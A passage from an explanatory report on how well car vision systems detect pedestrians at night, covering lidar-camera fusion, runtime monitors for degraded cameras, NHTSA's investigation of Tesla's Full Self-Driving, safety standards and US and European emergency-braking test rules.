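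$$U = 1 - e^{-d}$$

and multiplies the camera's features by $1-U$ before adding them to the lidar's. If $d$ is 2, only 14% of the camera's signal gets through.

When Mohan and colleagues trained their network on the damaged images without the uncertainty score, its result on the full validation set fell from 79.6 to 78.9. When they included the score, the result rose to 80.7.

One kind of image damage used to train UP-Fuse matches an image's colours to those of other datasets, including Dark Zurich, which contains many night photographs. UP-Fuse may therefore have learned something about how night looks, an advantage the other three networks may not have had. The test was also small, with only fifteen scenes, and a gain of 0.1 means that the camera barely improved the night-time result, though it did not make it worse.

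UP-Fuse is the fastest of the four methods, processing 5.7 frames a second on a data-centre graphics card. A car at 40 km/h travels about 2 m between those frames, so the method would have to run faster before a car could rely on it for emergency braking.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and has never sold one with lidar. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, describes how its chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended this. Musk called lidar a fool's errand in 2019 and a seductive local maximum in 2022. In August 2025 he argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe through "sensor contention", where the computer has to choose between sensors that disagree. Supporters of cameras also point out that people drive with their eyes alone, and that cameras are cheap enough to put on every car, so all of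 them can collect training data.

The results from Mohan and colleagues support the concern about contention, since three of their four networks combined the sensors badly, but the camera made the lidar's results worse. At night, contention is therefore as much a reason to ignore the camera as to remove the lidar, and UP-Fuse shows that software can learn which sensor to trust. The cost argument against lidar was strong when a unit cost as much as a luxury car, but is much weaker at around $200. Human eyesight also seems a poor standard for night driving, since about three quarters of the pedestrians killed in the US die in the dark, mostly hit by cars driven by people.

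Cameras alone can still work fairly well at night. The 2025 Tesla Model 3, which has no radar, avoided hitting AAA's adult-sized dummy in four of five night runs.

Smaller and fainter objects seem to be harder to detect at night. In October 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its driverless taxis in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. At their launch in June 2025 they had run until midnight. Musk said the main problem was avoiding pets at night, or "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert replies that low light and low contrast are the textbook weakness of cameras, and that lidar and radar handle both. According to Popa, Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars run around the clock. Its sixth-generation cars each carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

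Musk's remark is good evidence that Tesla's cameras have a weakness in the dark, because he had a strong incentive to play that weakness down. It does not show that the cameras miss pedestrians, who are much larger than kittens. Tesla also had only about 17 cars in Austin in August, so it may have had other reasons to limit its hours.

Tesla has also tried to improve its cameras' performance with an update called "Direct Photon-Count Capability". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), part of a defect investigation, NHTSA asks the company how far the update reduces problems such as glare. The update's name suggests that the software reads the sensor's raw signal instead of a processed picture. This may help at night, because in tests by Chen and colleagues, keeping a sensor's full 14 bits instead of 8 raised average precision in the dark by 3.5 points.

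NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but without the contents it is unclear in which conditions. The investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, and NHTSA notes in its letter that headlights may be enough for darkness alone.

### When each remedy became available

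The dates matter because product liability law often asks whether a safer design was feasible when the manufacturer sold the car.

| Year | Remedy | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Thermal camera | Cadillac offered one that showed the driver a picture |
| 2017 | Day-to-night image translation | Researchers published CycleGAN |
| 2018 | Labelled night images | BDD100K, with about 40% of its training images taken at night |
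| Until 2021 | Radar alongside cameras | Tesla fitted it as standard |
| 2022 | Adaptive high beams | US rules allowed them |
| 2023 | Teacher-student training for night detection | *2PCNet* |
| 2026 | Fusion that learns to distrust a dark camera | UP-Fuse, as research software |
| By 2026 | Lidar at about US$200 | Hesai sold hundreds of thousands per quarter |

Carmakers settle much of a car's design years before they sell it, and they need time to test a new technique, so a 2023 paper is weak evidence of what a 2023 car could have had. Labelled night images, by contrast, required no new technique. Any company able to label daytime footage could have labelled night footage too, even before 2018, by which time a large public collection existed.

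A manufacturer whose cars accept software updates can retrain its detector on night images and send the new version to cars already on the road. Adding lidar or a thermal camera to those cars would mean refitting each one.

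## Can a vision system tell when it cannot see?

A car can easily detect that it is night, but detecting that it has failed to see a pedestrian is much harder. A runtime monitor, which is software that checks a model in use, can look for darkness, for images unlike the training data, or for actual errors by the model. Only the errors cause harm, but darkness and unfamiliar images are easier to detect, so designers are tempted to use them as proxies for errors.

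### Detecting darkness

Many cars have a light sensor that switches on the headlamps, and a camera can provide the same information without one. The camera's software lengthens the exposure and raises the gain until the picture reaches a set brightness, so the settings show how dark the scene is. If a camera needs 1 ms and no gain at noon, and 33 ms and 16-fold gain now, the scene is about 500 times darker. The monitor reports darkness when this ratio stays above a limit for several seconds, so that driving under a bridge does not trigger it.

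Simple image-quality checks work in a similar way. The share of pixels at maximum brightness rises in glare, and the average difference between neighbouring pixels falls in fog. These checks need little computation but are crude, because a plain white lorry that fills the picture also lowers the average difference between neighbouring pixels.

A trained classifier, like the one Jeon and colleagues built, can do a light sensor's job from the image alone, though probably less reliably.

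Even a perfect measurement of darkness is little help in determining whether the detector is working. The Toyota Camry did far better than the Chevrolet Malibu in AAA's night tests, but a light sensor would have given the same reading in both cars.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. A common method for single images measures distance in feature space, the space of numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its answer. Engineers run the training images through the network, record these features at a late layer, and calculate their average $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. For a new image with features $z$, the squared distance is

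$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

If the features vary independently, this is a sum of squared deviations, each measured in units of that feature's normal spread. A feature that averages 10 on daytime images with a spread of 2, and is 4 on a new image, adds 9 to the total. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, for example the value that 99% of held-back daytime images stay below. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every three seconds, so the monitor has to average over many frames.

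A two-sample test compares whole batches of images instead. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a similarity function $k$ that equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they differ. If $x$ and $x'$ are two training images and $y$ and $y'$ two new ones,

$$MMD^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $E$ is the average over all such pairs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two daytime images, 0.5 between two night images and 0.2 across the two groups. The result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7. It would be zero, apart from chance, if both groups came from the same distribution. To allow for chance, engineers can mix the two groups, split the mixture at random many times and count how often a random split gives a result at least as large. That share is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a shift.

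Xu applied this test to BDD100K in 2025, after reducing each image to a smaller set of numbers that capture most of the variation between images. Each of 30 runs compared 1,000 daytime training images with 1,000 night images, and the p-values averaged 0.03. That is surprisingly weak evidence for such an obvious difference, so the reduction may have discarded much of the information that distinguishes night from day.

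When Xu added synthetic night images to the training set, the average p-value rose to 0.15 and the shift was no longer significant. But the detector trained without real night images did much worse at night than those trained with them. A test result showing no significant shift is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

The test would also be slow in a moving car. At 30 frames per second, a camera takes 33 seconds to collect 1,000 images, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 370 m. The test assumes independent images, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. It seems better suited to a manufacturer checking whether footage from its customers' cars has drifted from its training set.

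Xu objects more broadly that out-of-distribution detectors only react to a problem and so cannot guarantee safety. Although they offer no guarantee, a monitor that detects an unlit road before anyone steps onto it can still be useful.

A more serious weakness is that the detector can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and make an error on a familiar one. An empty road at night may look nothing like the training data, but it has no people for the detector to miss. Adding night images to the training set makes the detector better at night, but it also makes night images familiar, so the monitor stops raising alarms even though the detector still misses more people at night than by day.

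### Detecting errors

The detector's own confidence scores cannot reveal a missed pedestrian, because a detector gives no score to a box it never drew. Engineers can instead train a second network to predict misses:

1. They run the finished detector on labelled night images that it did not train on.
2. They mark each region of each image 1 if the detector missed a labelled person there, and 0 otherwise.
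3. They train a small network to predict these marks from the detector's internal features.
4. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted chance of a miss exceeds a threshold.

This needs labelled night images that could have been used to train the detector itself. UP-Fuse, the lidar-and-camera system described earlier, doesn't need those labels, but its extra network predicts only how badly the camera's features are distorted, not whether the detector has missed anyone.

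Any monitor that reads only the camera image has the same limit as the detector. For the black patch of roadside in the earlier invented example, even a perfect error predictor would output only 0.7%, too low to justify an alarm. If the car passes 100 such patches and they are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one hides someone. The monitor can identify areas where the detector would not find a person, but it cannot determine whether anyone is there.

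A second sensor can do better because it adds new information. When radar picks up an object in the car's path, the monitor calculates where the object should appear in the camera image and checks whether the detector has drawn a box there. If there is no box after several frames, one of the two sensors is wrong. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and radar independently misses 20%. The check then catches 80% of the camera's misses, and both sensors miss only 2% of pedestrians.

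Two sensors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. A small child is harder for both to detect, and dark clothing weakens a lidar's return as well as the camera image. Radar also detects metal road plates and signs that the camera correctly does not report as obstacles, and each of these can cause a false alarm.

A car with only cameras can compare images from cameras with overlapping views, but darkness affects all of them at once. It can also check for detected objects that vanish. A van 40 m ahead cannot disappear between two frames, so if its bounding box does, the detector has failed. This check does not work for a person the detector never found.

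### False alarms and softer alerts

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's vision is degraded in 1% of driving minutes, and that a monitor catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is right is

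$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 32\%$$

Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about twelve alarms a week, eight of them false. Drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually false, and some will complain to the manufacturer.

A designer can respond by raising the alarm threshold. If that cut false alarms to 0.5% of good minutes and detection to 70% of degraded ones, 59% of alarms would be correct, but the monitor would miss 30 degraded minutes in every 10,000 instead of 5. The designer could also make the system wait until it is surer, but a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 83 m during a three-second wait.

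The remaining option is to keep the alarms but make them less annoying, with a milder colour or no sound. This doesn't change the monitor's measured accuracy, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is less likely to notice a correct alarm.

Darkness is common, which makes alarms about it more reliable. If a quarter of driving minutes are dark, 94% of the alarms from a monitor with the same accuracy are correct. But a warning that appears on every night drive gives the driver no new information, so people will probably ignore it even though it is usually right.

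### The US investigation of Tesla

NHTSA has been investigating since 2024 whether Tesla's cars detect when glare, fog or airborne dust impairs their cameras. The case could set a precedent for how a regulator treats a vision system that fails to detect when it cannot see well, but it is not evidence that Tesla's cars miss people in the dark.

The system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes but still requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of reduced visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of these cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars.

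On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that this step could provide the basis for a recall. The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, with the death count still at one. NHTSA learned of two of the crashes from Tesla, the rest from mandatory crash reports or the media, and none from consumer complaints.

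The alleged defect also became more specific. In 2024 NHTSA described it as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was a failure of FSD's degradation detection, which should identify when the system's sensing has become unreliable and warn the driver. On this theory, a system could be defective even if no camera could have coped with the fog, because it should still have detected the problem in time for the driver to take over.

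Tesla built its degradation detection when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until just before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is good at detecting vehicles and works in glare, fog and dust, so checking the cameras against it might have exposed some of these misses. This is a guess, because ordinary car radar can have trouble telling a stopped vehicle from roadside metal, and the notice does not specify whether the vehicles ahead were moving.

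Tesla has since changed the system. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla had an incentive to credit its update, so this suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. "Affected" may also mean only an earlier alert. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system has the same defect, and in March it still did not know which cars had the update.

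Neither the nine crashes nor the 3.2 million cars is much use for estimating the risk. The 3.2 million includes cars equipped with FSD whose owners rarely use it or rarely use it in fog. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA had six more recent incidents to analyse when it upgraded the case.

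### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Among other things, it asked how long the system takes to recognise a visibility problem once one appears, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

NHTSA also asks about the training data for two models, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla must state how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, how many correct and false detections the model makes, and where Tesla set its threshold. It must also supply ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. The training data matters because distribution shift can affect a trained monitor too. If few of its training images show low sun on a dusty windscreen, it may miss that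 condition, just as a detector trained on daytime images can miss a pedestrian at night.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it did this, and what studies it made of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the warning and take over. It separately asks for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and for any resulting increase in missed detections. Pressure to reduce false alarms would explain both kinds of change, but Tesla's reasons are not public.

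The request that drew the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", the internal document mentioned earlier, which Tesla gave NHTSA during the first phase of the investigation. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. The title alone is weak evidence for this, since it could belong to a proposal that other engineers later refuted. NHTSA's description is better evidence because the agency has the document. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and how those limits relate to the conditions in all nine crashes. It also asks Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design changes.

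Musk has partly conceded the point. In private messages that Electrek published, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but maintained that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek's reporter replied that high-resolution radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that claim. His argument is about which sensors drive the car best. Even if he was right about the radar available in 2021, a radar too noisy to steer by might still be good enough to show that the cameras have stopped detecting the vehicle ahead.

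NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, and asks whether each one matches what the system can do and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A third contrasts FSD with systems that work "on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions". A driver who believes such claims has less reason to watch for fog, and so depends more on the monitor's warning.

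### Tesla's response

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. On 5 August the company asked for six more weeks to find and compile material for eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA agreed the next day, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The extension to 23 September covered "Radar Saves Us", the details of the crashes and the changes meant to reduce false detections. The answers about the failsafe models' training data, the softened alert and the public statements were still due in August.

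No public version of Tesla's answers seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and NHTSA does not seem to have announced a recall or closed the case. Much of the evidence may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier answer, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) sought the same protection for marked material on 22 incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for material on eight. Carmakers have legitimate trade secrets in such files, but keeping the files confidential prevents outsiders from checking how well the monitor works.

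### Would darkness count?

For this case, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". It adds in a footnote that a car may be able to clear darkness with its headlights, as it clears rain with its wipers. NHTSA also asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear, well-lit conditions, but does not ask the same about darkness. Tesla's answers will therefore probably contain little about night driving.

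The footnote overstates how well headlights clear the darkness when they are on low beam. In the IIHS test runs described earlier, cars on low beams typically braked early enough only at speeds up to 49 km/h, even when they reacted to the dummy. At 80 km/h on an unlit road, low beams do not clear the darkness far enough ahead to help a pedestrian. Because the footnote says only that headlights "may" clear it, NHTSA could still treat some night crashes as falling within its definition.

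If NHTSA decides that failing to recognise glare is a defect, a similar argument about darkness would be stronger in one respect, because any car with automatic headlamps already detects darkness, while glare and dust can be hard to recognise. A manufacturer could hardly argue that its system could not detect that it was night. The manufacturer would have to explain why the system kept driving too fast to detect a pedestrian in time to stop.

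A system that controls the car's speed could, without any alarm, keep the car slow enough to stop within the system's detection range. Suppose tests show that the system reliably detects a person in dark clothing 30 m ahead on low beams. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes as hard as the tyres allow, it can stop in time only below about 70 km/h. This limit would also slow the car on every unlit road where it had to use low beams, including the many with nobody on them.

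## What must be shown before a system is approved for night use?

Neither US nor EU law currently requires the maker of an ordinary car to show how often its vision system misses pedestrians at night. Under engineering standards, manufacturers should look for such weaknesses and justify the remaining risk, but the standards set no pass mark. A US rule will require cars to stop for a pedestrian dummy in the dark from September 2029, unless NHTSA postpones it. The pedestrian tests in the UN braking regulation used in Europe take place only in daylight.

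### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Engineers list the possible malfunctions and rate each by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could cope. The rating determines how strict the design requirements are. At the strictest level, the target for random hardware faults is fewer than ten dangerous failures per billion hours of operation.

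A detector trained on daytime images can meet that target and still miss most people on an unlit road. It can miss them while the camera is working as designed and the processor is calculating correctly.

Having too few night images in the training data is arguably a fault under ISO 26262, which also covers design mistakes, but this is hard to establish without a measurable requirement for night performance. If the specification required the detector to find 99% of pedestrians at 0.2 lux, a model that found 60% would violate it. But engineers use machine learning because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, and a specification that only requires the system to "detect pedestrians" doesn't clearly define when poor night vision becomes a malfunction.

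### Darkness as a triggering condition

ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written for this gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The detector's weakness at night is a functional insufficiency, and darkness is the triggering condition that turns it into a hazard. For pedestrian AEB, the process runs roughly as follows:

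1. Engineers describe what the system should do and where, for example brake for pedestrians at up to 60 km/h, by day and at night.
2. They identify the hazard, which here is that the car does not brake for a person in its path.
3. They look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause it, such as a detector trained on few night images and a road without street lamps.
4. They estimate the risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, a limit that the manufacturer has to set and justify.
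5. If the risk is too high, they change the design or restrict the operational design domain, then estimate again.
6. They test the conditions they know about and search for ones they have missed.
7. They decide whether the evidence justifies release, and keep watching for new problems after the car goes on sale.

In step 2, manufacturers have some room to argue that a missed pedestrian is a lost benefit rather than a hazard, because a car whose AEB fails to react is no more dangerous than one without AEB, and the driver is still supposed to brake. The hazard that deserves attention is then unnecessary braking. This argument is defensible for a system that only backs up an attentive driver, but not for a driverless car, which has nobody else to brake.

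Few manufacturers publish the numbers needed for step 4, so the following ones are invented. A million cars each drive 12,000 km a year, a tenth of it on unlit roads at night, for a total of 1.2 billion km at night on such roads. Once in every 10 million of those kilometres, a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver does not brake in time, which gives 120 encounters a year. If AEB fails in 40% of them, as it did in AAA's night runs, the cars hit 48 people whom a perfect system would have saved. Cutting the failure rate to 5% reduces this to six. A calculation cannot settle whether six is acceptable, and ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the limit.

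The design changes available in step 5 are the remedies described earlier, such as labelled night images, better lighting and another sensor. Restricting the operational design domain is cheaper and works well for a driverless taxi, which can stay in the depot after sunset. It achieves much less for AEB, because switching the system off in the dark prevents it from failing at night but makes pedestrians no safer.

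Step 6 is the hardest, because engineers have to find dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of. Kidd and Spivey found that reflective strips at a pedestrian's joints kept two SUVs from braking at all, which few people would have predicted. A manufacturer could have completed the first five steps carefully, tested only ordinary dark clothing and released the car in good faith without discovering this failure.

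### Training data and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning to the two older standards. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) The specification treats a dataset like any other safety-related component. Engineers derive requirements for the data from the conditions in which the car will drive, then check that the data meet them. The data should represent those conditions, have accurate labels and leave no important gaps. The test data should also be independent of the training data.

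For night driving, this means planning the dataset as a grid. Three light levels, four kinds of clothing and three distances make 36 combinations, and each needs enough examples. Collecting more footage doesn't guarantee that. If one pedestrian in 500 wears reflective strips, 20,000 night images with two pedestrians each contain about 80 people wearing them, and perhaps none at the edge of the headlight beam. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the engineers would be expected to notice the gap and either fill it or justify leaving it. The document does not specify how many night images are enough.

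UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards body now called UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that the car avoids pedestrians on unlit roads at up to 50 km/h. Narrower claims, each with its own test results, would support it, for example that the sensors detect a person in dark clothing at 40 m and that the car can stop within that distance.

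UL 4600 has long checklists of things that the writers of a safety case might forget, and an independent assessor checks the finished case. The manufacturer also has to define measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are on the road. If the safety case assumes that the system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the fleet's records suggest one in 100, the argument has failed even if nobody has been hurt.

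The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved, which weakens the case. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. An independent assessor reduces this problem but does not remove it, especially if the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor.

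### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to support the claim that its system misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in the dark. If the true miss rate is $p$ and encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters in a row without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

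For a miss rate of 1%, this gives 299. A handy approximation is $3/p$.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss | For 12 separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 348 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 359,472 |

The last column is for a manufacturer that wants the same assurance for all 12 combinations of four kinds of clothing and three light levels. At ten minutes per run, 3,588 runs would keep one test track busy for about 75 eight-hour nights. That is expensive, but a carmaker could easily afford it. Showing a miss rate below 0.01% in every combination would take about 20 years on the same track.

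Even these figures are optimistic. With twelve separate tests at 95% confidence, a system that falls short in all twelve has up to a 46% chance of passing at least one by luck. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 546 encounters per combination, or 6,552 in all. A system also fails a test if it misses once, and the manufacturer then needs 473 encounters with no more than one miss, provided it set that rule in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets a passing result, the stated confidence level no longer holds.

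A good system can easily fail such a test. One that misses 0.5% of pedestrians, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. A system would need a true miss rate of about 0.1% to have a reasonable chance (74%) of passing.

A manufacturer needs separate evidence for its claims about each combination of clothing and lighting, unless it can show that results from one combination carry over to another. Testing only the combination expected to be hardest, such as black clothing on an unlit road, would be sensible if performance always improved with brightness, but the CX-5 in Kidd and Spivey's tests slowed less for white clothing than for black at 20 lux.

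### Why video frames do not count

A detector tends to give the same result in consecutive frames of the same person, so each extra frame adds little evidence. This limits the value of collecting 299 frames in ten seconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number of frames per encounter and $\rho$ the correlation between results for frames from the same encounter. Ten encounters of three seconds each produce 900 frames. If the correlation is 0.9, they are worth about as much as 11 independent frames, far short of 299.

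Repeated track runs have a milder form of the same problem. Passing 299 tests with one dummy on one track shows that the car reliably stops for that dummy on that track, but not that it would stop for 299 different people, whose height, clothing, gait and surroundings all vary. For the tests to be independent, they have to sample those differences as they occur on real roads.

Cars already on the road encounter far more pedestrians than any test track can provide, but their misses are hard to count because a car has no record of a person it never detected. A manufacturer can fit some cars with lidar or thermal cameras and compare their detections with the vision system's, though these reference sensors will also miss some people. Simulation can produce millions of encounters at little expense, but if the simulated darkness is unrealistic, they will all share the same error.

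Evidence gathered before a model is retrained applies to the old version. Engineers can check the new detector within hours by replaying recorded night footage through it, but they need at least some new track runs to check whether the whole car brakes in time.

### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA may later buy one and test it, and a failure can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA's 2024 braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the manufacturer does not have to run NHTSA's tests itself. It must exercise "due care", and can rely on simulation or tougher tests of its own.

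European countries use type approval. Before a model can be sold, a national authority or a technical service working for it tests an example and examines the manufacturer's documents. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them.

In Europe, an official can ask about night performance before a car is approved for sale, but mostly checks what the regulations specify. US manufacturers face no such check, so they can't point to a government approval if a car later proves dangerous. For night-time braking, what the tests require matters more than who runs them, and the US rule is much stricter.

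### The US tests in the dark

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 applies to cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. It includes three tests in darkness, all with an adult-sized dummy. Light in these tests must not exceed 0.2 lux, a level NHTSA compares to moonlight with a little stray light from buildings and signs.

| Dummy | Speed of the car |
|---|---|
| Crossing from the right at 5 km/h | any from 10 to 60 km/h |
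| Standing in the car's path | any from 10 to 55 km/h |
| Walking ahead in the same direction at 5 km/h | any from 10 to 65 km/h |

The car must pass each test on low beams and again on high beams. It passes only if it does not touch the dummy, and a failed run cannot be repeated. These requirements are demanding, since cars on low beams in the IIHS test runs described earlier typically braked early enough only up to 49 km/h.

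Carmakers objected to the ban on contact. Honda proposed allowing impacts at up to 15 km/h in tests above 50 km/h, because such impacts rarely cause severe injuries. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's US trade group, argued that a car designed never to touch the dummy might brake too readily for pedestrians who were not going to step out. NHTSA replied that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid had avoided the dummy in every test scenario at every speed, though Toyota had not designed it to meet the rule. In a later response to industry petitions, NHTSA (2024) added that the car that met the requirements cost less than the average new car.

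The Alliance and others also asked for repeated runs, for example a pass for five successes out of seven, but NHTSA refused. Suppose a car hits the dummy in one run out of ten, whatever the scenario or beam. It would pass all six combinations 53% of the time with one run of each, and 86% of the time if each required five successes out of seven.

Even the stricter version is weak evidence of reliability, because six clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. NHTSA responds that the manufacturer must be sure each car would pass whenever the agency tests it. A company that wanted a 99% chance of passing all six runs would need a failure rate below 0.17% per run, and it would take about 1,800 clean runs to demonstrate that rate. The standard does not require those runs, but the threat of a recall gives the company a reason to do similar testing.

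The tests leave large gaps. No test covers dusk or a lit street, where the light level falls between those of the daylight and dark tests. NHTSA does not test in rain or fog. The only child-sized dummy appears in a daylight test, although off-the-shelf detectors miss children far more often than adults at night. The two tests for false braking, one over a steel plate and one between two parked cars, also take place in daylight. A system that brakes much too readily at night could therefore pass the dark tests.

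NHTSA concedes that real roads vary in ways a standard cannot test efficiently. The agency was defending its estimate of the rule's benefits, but this variation also limits what the tests can prove.

### The 2029 deadline

The compliance date is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The delay was still only a proposal in early December 2026, despite NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and the 2029 date was still the law. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment.

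The Alliance, which represents carmakers, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The court put the case on hold the following month at the new administration's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

NHTSA's reason for the delay is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on how often cars brake unnecessarily and how dangerous that is. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, calls the extension "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds it confusing that the same government is speeding up approval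 of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

The test results suggest that many cars would fail today, but they are not good evidence that the requirement is out of reach. NHTSA relied on the Corolla in 2024, and AAA's Camry stopped for the dummy in all five of its night runs at 40 km/h. The Alliance fairly replies that one successful model doesn't show that every manufacturer can equip every model by 2029. It also points out that NHTSA's best car in the tests with a vehicle ahead made contact on at least one run in the hardest condition, and a single collision is a failure under the rule.

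NHTSA estimated in 2024 that its automatic emergency braking rule would save at least 362 lives a year, counting crashes between cars as well as those with pedestrians, at a cost of about $354 million a year. On that estimate, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths. The actual number is probably lower, because some manufacturers will meet the standard early, and a rushed system that braked for shadows would cause some crashes. A shorter extension for only the tests in the dark would have been a natural compromise. NHTSA's original 2023 proposal gave carmakers an extra year for some of those tests, but the final rule replaced the staged deadlines with a single later one.

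### The UN rules used in Europe

The EU has required new car models to have automatic emergency braking (AEB) that detects pedestrians and cyclists since July 2024, and all new cars since July 2026. Manufacturers can meet the requirement through UN Regulation No. 152. In its second series of amendments, the pedestrian test uses a child-sized dummy crossing at 5 km/h in at least 2,000 lux of natural light, and there is no pedestrian test in the dark.

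Under Regulation 152, the system may perform worse in conditions other than those specified. It must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it works in those conditions, but no minimum performance is set for them. A car that always stopped for the dummy at noon but always hit it at midnight could therefore pass the braking tests. The daytime requirement is also looser than the American one. Regulation 152 permits a limited number of failed runs, and commenters on the US rule noted that it allows impacts at up to 40 km/h in some tests.

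European buyers get some protection from Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that rates cars for safety and tests pedestrian braking at night. A carmaker that wants five stars has a commercial reason to make its braking work well in the dark, but it can still sell the car if it accepts a lower rating.
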